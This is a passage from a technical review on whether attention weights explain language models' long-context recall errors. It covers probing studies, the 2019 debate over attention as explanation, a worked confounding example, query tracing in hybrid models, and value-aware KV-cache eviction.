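The percentages are also shares of attention's contribution at that step, which was only part of the effect. In Gemma-3-12B, replacing the residual stream at that step improved the preference for a valid answer by 4.96, compared with 2.18 for the full attention output and 1.47 for the value vectors alone. When Jiang and colleagues intervened on the value vectors and let two models continue writing, the share of valid answers rose by 5.9 points in Llama-3-8B and 5.5 in Qwen3-14B. For Llama, the gap between conflicting and supportive texts was 43 to 58 points.

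Another of their results suggests that measuring attention on the retrieved text alone would miss much of that text's influence. They identified directions in the heads' outputs that distinguish conflicting runs from supportive ones, then removed these directions from new conflicting runs. Removing the directions that came from the retrieved text increased the preference for valid answers by 0.11 to 0.22, while removing those from the rest of the prompt increased it by 0.63 to 0.95. Other tokens seem to carry information about the conflict by the time the answer starts.

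### Information that the model has but doesn't use

Probes often recover the right item from a model that answers wrongly. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used the JSON task with 100 random pairs. Probes on the last token's activations could identify the target pair's place in the list almost perfectly, even when Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B gave the wrong value. Encoding a pair's location is not the same as encoding its value, though, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might encode the location but fail to use it.

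Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) probed for the value itself in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. Their prompts assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, then ask for the first key's value. The filler repeats the second key's value 12 times to mislead the model. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right about 20% of the time. When it chose a wrong value, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right one in 74% of cases (chance would be about 2%). With 512 tokens, the model was always wrong, and the probe recovered the right value in 39% of cases.

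Karim and colleagues interpret these cases as failures to route available information to the answer. But they did not measure attention, and a probe can succeed even when the model attends mostly to the wrong item. If a head gives the target 0.10 of its attention and a competitor 0.40, its output contains both values, and a probe may learn to pick out the weaker one. In Guo and colleagues' dialogues, probes could usually read the current value when the model gave an old one, yet shifting attention corrected most of the errors.

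Karim and colleagues also copied the outputs of single blocks from successful runs into failed ones. Late attention outputs generally increased the right value's lead, by up to 18% of the gap in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 36% in Gemma-2-2B. The output of the last feed-forward block reduced it by about a fifth in both models. They conclude that late feed-forward blocks corrupt the answer. But if copying in the successful run's output reduces the right value's lead, these blocks can't explain why one run succeeded and the other failed. They may reduce the lead in both runs. The difference more likely came through attention, either because the heads attended elsewhere or because the tokens they attended to had different content.

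With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This doesn't show that the model was already attending to the right item when it failed, because a copy near the question should also attract more attention.

Another of their conditions is better evidence that a model can answer wrongly without favoring a rival value. With a single assignment followed by 128 tokens of repetitive filler, Qwen2.5-3B scored the right value above every other candidate value in 99.6% of trials, but ranked it first in its whole vocabulary in only 6.5%. In all the other trials, its top choice was not one of the values. It may have been continuing the repetition. Comparing attention on the target with attention on rival values would not reveal this kind of failure.

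Models without ordinary attention can also store values that they fail to return. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) examined 13 recurrent models that had failed to learn recall and answered correctly about 3 to 14% of the time. A decoder that used the queried pair's own stored key recovered the value from their memory in 52.3% of cases, compared with 5.2% when it used another pair's key. The values were often in memory, but the errors could come from how the models look them up as well as how they use the result.

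### Facts missing from the written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, it may attend to a fact without mentioning it. In *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens*, Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2025) hid two facts in a long text: Nancy is 92, and Quinn is 77 years younger than Nancy. They then asked models how old Quinn is. Models often found the statement about Quinn but then wrote that they didn't know Nancy's age.

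In one such failure, the model gave considerable attention to both facts while writing the first words of its reasoning. It later attended to one of them again, but not to the missing fact. So it had attended to the right item, but not at the step where it needed it. Whether this counts as a selection failure or a readout failure depends on when one measures attention.

Their method uses this early attention to find the missing facts:

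1. Let the model write its reasoning, and average the attention from those words to each part of the context, over all heads in the last quarter of the layers.
2. Discard any part that nearly every word attends to strongly, since it is probably an attention sink.
3. Add the ten highest-ranked parts to the prompt and ask the model to answer again.

At 32,000 tokens, using all the words of reasoning raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 14% to 57%. Using only the ten words whose prediction depended most on the context raised it to 61%. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 70% to 81% with all the words.

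The gains don't necessarily show that the model had recognized which facts it needed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reasoning with 150 random words, attention from those words still raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy to 48%. Because the random words came after the question, they could have carried some information about it. But the prompt introduces each hidden fact as a "special magic message", so the facts may attract attention because they stand out from the surrounding essays.

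On more natural questions, the benefit was smaller or absent. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 18% to 23% at 32,000 tokens with attention from all the reasoning. On HotpotQA, its average over all lengths stayed at 63%. Each score comes from 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

### Which tasks favor which failure

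Selection failures seem to dominate when the answer is one of several similar items in the context and the model only has to copy it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) gives an unusually direct example, in which a model that processes images lists the matching panels in a strip of ten. Its most common mistake is to skip one. When it answered correctly, the heads that look for the next panel attended most to the right one 95.6% of the time. When it skipped a panel, they did so only 25.4% of the time, and 68.3% of the time they attended most to the panel the model then named. Another group of heads, which track the last panel written, was right in every skip, so the model had kept its place in the strip but selected the wrong next panel.

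The evidence on key-value recall with rivals fits the same pattern. Guo and colleagues corrected old-value errors by shifting attention, and the threshold Liu found in *a\** suggests that the readout can tolerate a moderate loss of attention. The probes of Lu and colleagues are consistent with readout failures in lists without rivals, but they don't establish how common those failures are.

Readout failures are more likely when the model has to do something with the item after finding it. In N-back it must compare two letters, and in NoLiMa it must work out what a sentence implies. Boosting attention to the right turn corrected few errors on Xiao and colleagues' question about background sounds, which also fits this pattern. Du and colleagues' results on school mathematics may fit too, because the models recited problems from a long context more reliably than they solved them there.

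To tell the two apart in long-context recall, researchers would have to measure both factors on the same errors. They could select heads that affect the answer, find the wrong answers for which the target received more attention than its strongest rival, and check whether the target's value vectors still favored the correct value. If they did, the error must have arisen in other heads or later layers. If they didn't, the target's content had already degraded before the heads read it, most likely while the model was processing the list.

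## What attention weights can and cannot explain

Researchers used attention weights to explain models' outputs well before they applied them to long-context recall. In 2019, they began to dispute whether the weights justify such explanations. The dispute concerned classifiers, such as a model that judges whether a film review is positive. Most were BiLSTMs, which read a text one word at a time in both directions and give each word a vector that can contain information from any other word. A single attention step averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

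### Two tests on classifiers

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention explains a prediction, the words with the most weight should also matter most by other measures, and changing the weights a lot should change the prediction.

To test the first idea, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input) and by how much the prediction changed when the word was removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged across datasets from 0.08 to 0.47 in BiLSTMs, and from 0.48 to 0.84 in a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. The difference suggests that much of the problem is that BiLSTMs mix information between words,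 so a large weight on one word may pass on information from another.

Gradients are not a ground truth either. *Order in the Court* (2021), a later comparison of explanation methods, calls them "prone to disagreement" in its subtitle, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily count against attention in particular. But in Jain and Wallace's data, the other two measures agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

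For the second test, they kept the word vectors fixed and replaced the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the prediction very little. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they often found some. One film review got a firmly negative score of 0.01 whether the attention was on "waste" or on "was".

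A model that detected diabetes from hospital records was an exception. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably, plausibly because the prediction depended on a few words. Key-value recall is more like this case than the film-review case, since only one pair contains the answer.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether the weights show which of the attention layer's own inputs matter, whatever those inputs contain. In a model that attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer, they set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. This changed the classification of only about 9 to 14% of texts.

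They then removed items one by one, in order of either attention or gradient, until the classification changed. In every model that mixed information between words, gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention order did. In models without this mixing, attention order did about as well as gradient order or better.

Redundancy in the text could explain some of these results, as Serrano and Smith suggest. If several sentences show that a question is about sport, removing the most important one changes nothing. A list with a single target pair has no such redundancy, although a model may have several heads that can read the pair.

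### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model learns its attention layer together with its other layers, so no trained model may ever produce weights that were chosen separately for each text. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation even if others exist. A classifier reduces a 179-word review to a single number, and many different averages can give the same number.

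They proposed four tests of their own. In the results below, F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fix all attention weights to be equal | F1 barely fell on news topics (0.964 to 0.960) but fell more on diabetes (0.775 to 0.706) |
| Retrain from different random starting points | Attention was stable on short film-review sentences but varied widely on records without diabetes |
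| Give the BiLSTM's weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately | F1 on diabetes was 0.753, compared with 0.404 for equal weights |
| Train a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention | This worked on all four datasets, but on three of them the new weights helped the simpler model much less than the originals |

The first test shows that some of the datasets were poorly suited to testing whether attention explains predictions, because if a model does as well with equal weights, its attention can't explain much. The third test shows that the original weights pick out informative words, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words for its predictions.

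Wiegreffe and Pinter also concede that the fourth test should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports that other researchers went further and trained models to put little attention weight on words that the models demonstrably used.

Much of the disagreement depends on what an explanation is for. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. Someone who wants to predict or repair recall errors needs a faithful explanation.

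### Weight times length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, brought the discussion to transformers. They argued that a token's contribution depends on the length of its transformed value vector as well as on its weight:

$$\lVert a_j\, v_j W_O \rVert = a_j\, \lVert v_j W_O \rVert$$

In BERT, a transformer that encodes text but doesn't generate it, attention heads put large weights on the separator tokens that mark the ends of passages, but the vectors of these tokens were short. Across separator tokens, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely canceled out and the tokens contributed little. Attention sinks in generative models work in much the same way.

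The product was also more informative in a German-to-English translation system. Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the highest score and compared the results with matches made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with the product.

A vector's length shows only how much a token contributes, not which answer it favors. A competing item with a long value vector would get a high score even if it pushed the model towards the wrong answer, 7350. Decomposing a logit into weight times content avoids this problem.

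In *Warranted Attention*, Yu and Ha (2026) tried to teach a model which contributions to pass on. They multiplied each item's weighted value vector by a learned factor between 0.05 and 1 that depends on both the query and the item. On HotpotQA, the factor averaged 0.89 for passages that supported the answer, 0.51 for hard distractors and 0.47 for random ones. The model had evidently learned a distinction that the attention weights alone did not fully capture, but its rate of selecting unsupported passages fell only from 22.7% to 22.2%.

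### From classifiers to generative models

The mixing problem also affects today's generative models and is probably worse in them, because dozens of layers move information between tokens before a late head reads it. Key-value recall depends on this mixing, which lets a query about the river match the digits of the code. So a head that attends to the digits is attending to everything the vector at that position contains.

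The finding that alternative attention weights can leave the output unchanged applies less well to recall. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) stresses that a classifier chooses from only a few labels, whereas a model that generates text chooses from its whole vocabulary. Many weighted averages of a film review will produce "negative", but few weighted averages of a key-value list will produce 4821. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that, among Jain and Wallace's tasks, question answering on CNN news articles was one where, unlike for the classifiers, it was particularly hard to find shuffled weights that left the output unchanged.

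Serrano and Smith warn that because a language model has a large vocabulary, almost any edit might change its output. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the edited token was important, so recall experiments need control edits much more than classifier experiments do.

The number of heads also affects how much attention weights can explain. The models in the original debate mostly had a single attention mechanism, so all the information from the text passed through the weights under study. In a transformer with a thousand heads, information can bypass any one of them. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) cautions that both sides drew their conclusions from a few architectures and a specific set of applications.

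*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a case where attention to an instruction was nearly the same whether the model followed it or not. The model was told not to use a certain word. In prompts where the pressure to use the word was high, the word's mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper calls attention weights a routing signal, "not a direct indicator of information use". But the figures are averages over all heads, which could hide a large difference in a few of them.

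### What an explanation of a recall error would need

Suppose that a model answers 7350 instead of 4821, and a researcher proposes that it did so because certain heads attended to the rival. Five kinds of evidence would support this:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Prediction on new trials | In new prompts, with the heads chosen beforehand, more attention on the rival goes with more answers of 7350, even when the number of rivals is the same |
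| Necessity | Giving these heads the attention weights from a matched successful run removes the error |
| Sufficiency | Giving the successful run the weights from the failed run makes it answer 7350 |
| Specificity | The same edits to other heads or other tokens don't have these effects |
| Origin | An earlier computation accounts for why the heads attended to the rival |

Guo and colleagues come closest to meeting these requirements. They corrected most of the answers that gave an old value by shifting attention, and this intervention passed a control with random heads. They also traced part of the error to the old values' key vectors.

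The shifts in attention were large enough that they could have corrected errors with other causes, which weakens the evidence. Substituting the weights from a matched successful run would be a fairer test, because it would change only the weights that differed between the successful and failed runs.

A finding that one head is unnecessary for recall is also hard to interpret, because other heads may retrieve the same value. A joint test of all the heads that retrieve it would reduce this problem but make general damage to the model more likely, so the controls would matter more.

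### A common cause

A rival item can lower attention on the target and also raise the loss in other ways. For example, unmeasured heads may copy the rival's code, or the rival may change the target's vectors before the measured heads read them. Attention on the target then predicts the loss partly because the rival affects both.

An invented model shows how far prediction and causation can diverge. The table gives its loss in nats for each combination of attention and context:

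| | Attention on the target: 0.60 | Attention on the target: 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Rival present | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Without intervention, only two of the four combinations occur. Prompts without a rival have an attention of 0.60 and no loss, while prompts with a rival have an attention of 0.20 and a loss of 2.4. A straight line relating loss to log(1/*a\**) therefore predicts every loss exactly. Its slope is 2.2, close to the slope Liu measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

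The other two combinations require an intervention. If an experimenter restores attention to 0.60 with the rival still present, the loss falls by 1.4 nats. The rival causes the remaining 1.0 by routes other than the measured attention. If the experimenter instead removes the rival but moves the same attention from the target to the sink, the loss is 0.3 nats, because no other code is competing to be the answer. The effect of attention is 0.3 nats without the rival and 1.4 with it, both smaller than the 2.4 estimated from the correlation.

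Liu's regressions can't separate these routes. Attention tracked the loss even when every context contained rivals, so it does more than indicate that a rival is present. But it could still indicate how strong the rivals are. A rival just before the question might both draw more attention from the measured heads and influence other heads more, and controlling for the number of rivals wouldn't correct for that.

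### Where the query comes from

Attention weights are computed from query and key vectors, which earlier layers build. Zeng and colleagues traced the query in hybrid models such as Qwen3.5-9B. In that model, softmax layer 19 does the first successful lookup, immediately after linear-attention layers 16 to 18.

The experiment used pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, such as one about "banana" and one about "ginger". Zeng and colleagues copied the output of layers 16 to 18 at the last position from the banana prompt into the ginger prompt. The model then gave the value for "banana" in 97 to 99% of cases, depending on the prompt format. Attention in layer 19 also moved to the banana entry. Copying the output of any other block of linear-attention layers had no effect.

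The copied output probably didn't contain the answer itself. When the researchers cut the model off before layer 19, it could only guess among the values in the dictionary.

To see which side of the match had changed, they recomputed the attention in layer 19 after removing the block's influence from either the query or the key vectors:

| Vectors computed without layers 16 to 18 | Queried entry gets the most attention | Its typical attention relative to another entry |
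|---|---|---|
| None | (not needed for comparison) | about 230 times |
| Query vectors | about half of prompts | about 4 times |
| Key vectors | all prompts | about 120 times |

These layers therefore act mainly on the query, using information stored while the model processed the question. Copying their fixed-size state just before the last token redirected 99% of answers, but copying only their input at the last token redirected none.

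In the edited ginger prompt, *a\**, the attention on the right entry, would be low and the answer would be wrong. This would be a selection failure, but it started in the three layers before the head that made the selection. Boosting attention to the ginger entry might correct the answer without revealing that the query was wrong. Guo and colleagues found that many of their errors came instead from the key vectors of old values, so a low *a\** can result from a problem with either the query or the keys.

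The study also shows that a component can be sufficient to determine an answer without being necessary. In Qwen3.5-9B, the output of layers 16 to 18 was enough to determine the answer, but later softmax layers could compensate for its removal. They could not in Qwen3.5-0.8B, where removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13%. In Qwen3.5-27B, several blocks guide different softmax layers. Copying all of these blocks together redirected 98% of answers, but removing them all left accuracy at 100%. Model size alone doesn't explain these differences, because the same removal reduced accuracy to 34% in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

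These errors were artificial, and the dictionaries had only eight pairs. The results show how a model selects the entry to look up, but not how often a faulty query causes errors in long contexts.

### Discarding tokens that get little attention

The link between attention and importance also has a practical use. A model stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token in a cache, which takes up a lot of memory when the context is long. Eviction methods save memory by deleting the vectors of tokens that receive little attention. Dangal and Shakya point out that these methods assume attention reflects causal importance. Mistaken deletions are permanent, since later tokens can't attend to the deleted vectors.

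Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 16 tasks from LongBench, a set of long-context tests, and kept 5% or 10% of the tokens in the cache. SnapKV, which scores tokens by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt, scored 1.79 points lower on average than the full cache. H2O, which adds up attention from the whole prompt, scored 26.60 points lower.

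Both methods rely on attention weights, so much of the difference between them comes from where they take those weights from. Early tokens collect more total attention because more tokens come after them and can attend to them. Correcting for this reduced H2O's deficit to 9.47 points.

Zhang and colleagues then added information from the value vectors. Take a group of neighboring tokens with attention mass $a$ and average value vector $\mu$, in a head whose weighted average of all value vectors is $o$. If one deletes the group and rescales the other weights to sum to one, the head's average changes by

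$$\frac{o - a\mu}{1-a} - o = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(o - \mu)$$

The value-aware score is the squared length of this change, summed over selected heads and positions. A group can receive a lot of attention and still be safe to delete if its content resembles the average. For example, deleting a group with 0.30 of the attention and a distance of 0.1 between $\mu$ and $o$ changes the average by 0.04, while deleting one with 0.05 of the attention and a distance of 2 changes it by 0.11.

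They replaced SnapKV's score with this one and left everything else unchanged, in 96 combinations of task, model and cache size. The average gain was only 0.20 points, but it depended on whether SnapKV had done any harm to begin with:

| | Combinations | Share improved by the value-aware score | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache better than SnapKV | 62 | 72.6% | +0.54 points |
| Full cache no better than SnapKV | 34 | 32.4% | −0.44 points |

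Part of this contrast is a statistical artifact. If SnapKV happens to score badly on a set of examples, both the full cache and the value-aware method will look better by comparison. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by using half of the examples to sort the combinations and the other half to measure the change. The shares of combinations that improved were then 64.0% and 40.2%, and the average changes were +0.32 and −0.20 points. The second change was no longer distinguishable from zero. The pattern remains, but it is weaker than the table suggests.

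Value information also helped less when the evidence was spread over parts of the text that depend on each other. Among the combinations in which the full cache was better, the new score lowered results on these tasks by an average of 0.59 points and raised results on the other tasks by an average of 0.69 points. The score rates each group of tokens separately, but an answer may need several groups together.

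When a user asks more than one question about a key-value list, attention weights from one question can also be a poor guide to which pairs the model will need for the next. Attention from a question about the river may justify keeping the river pair and deleting the garden pair, but the model will need the garden pair if the next question is about the garden.
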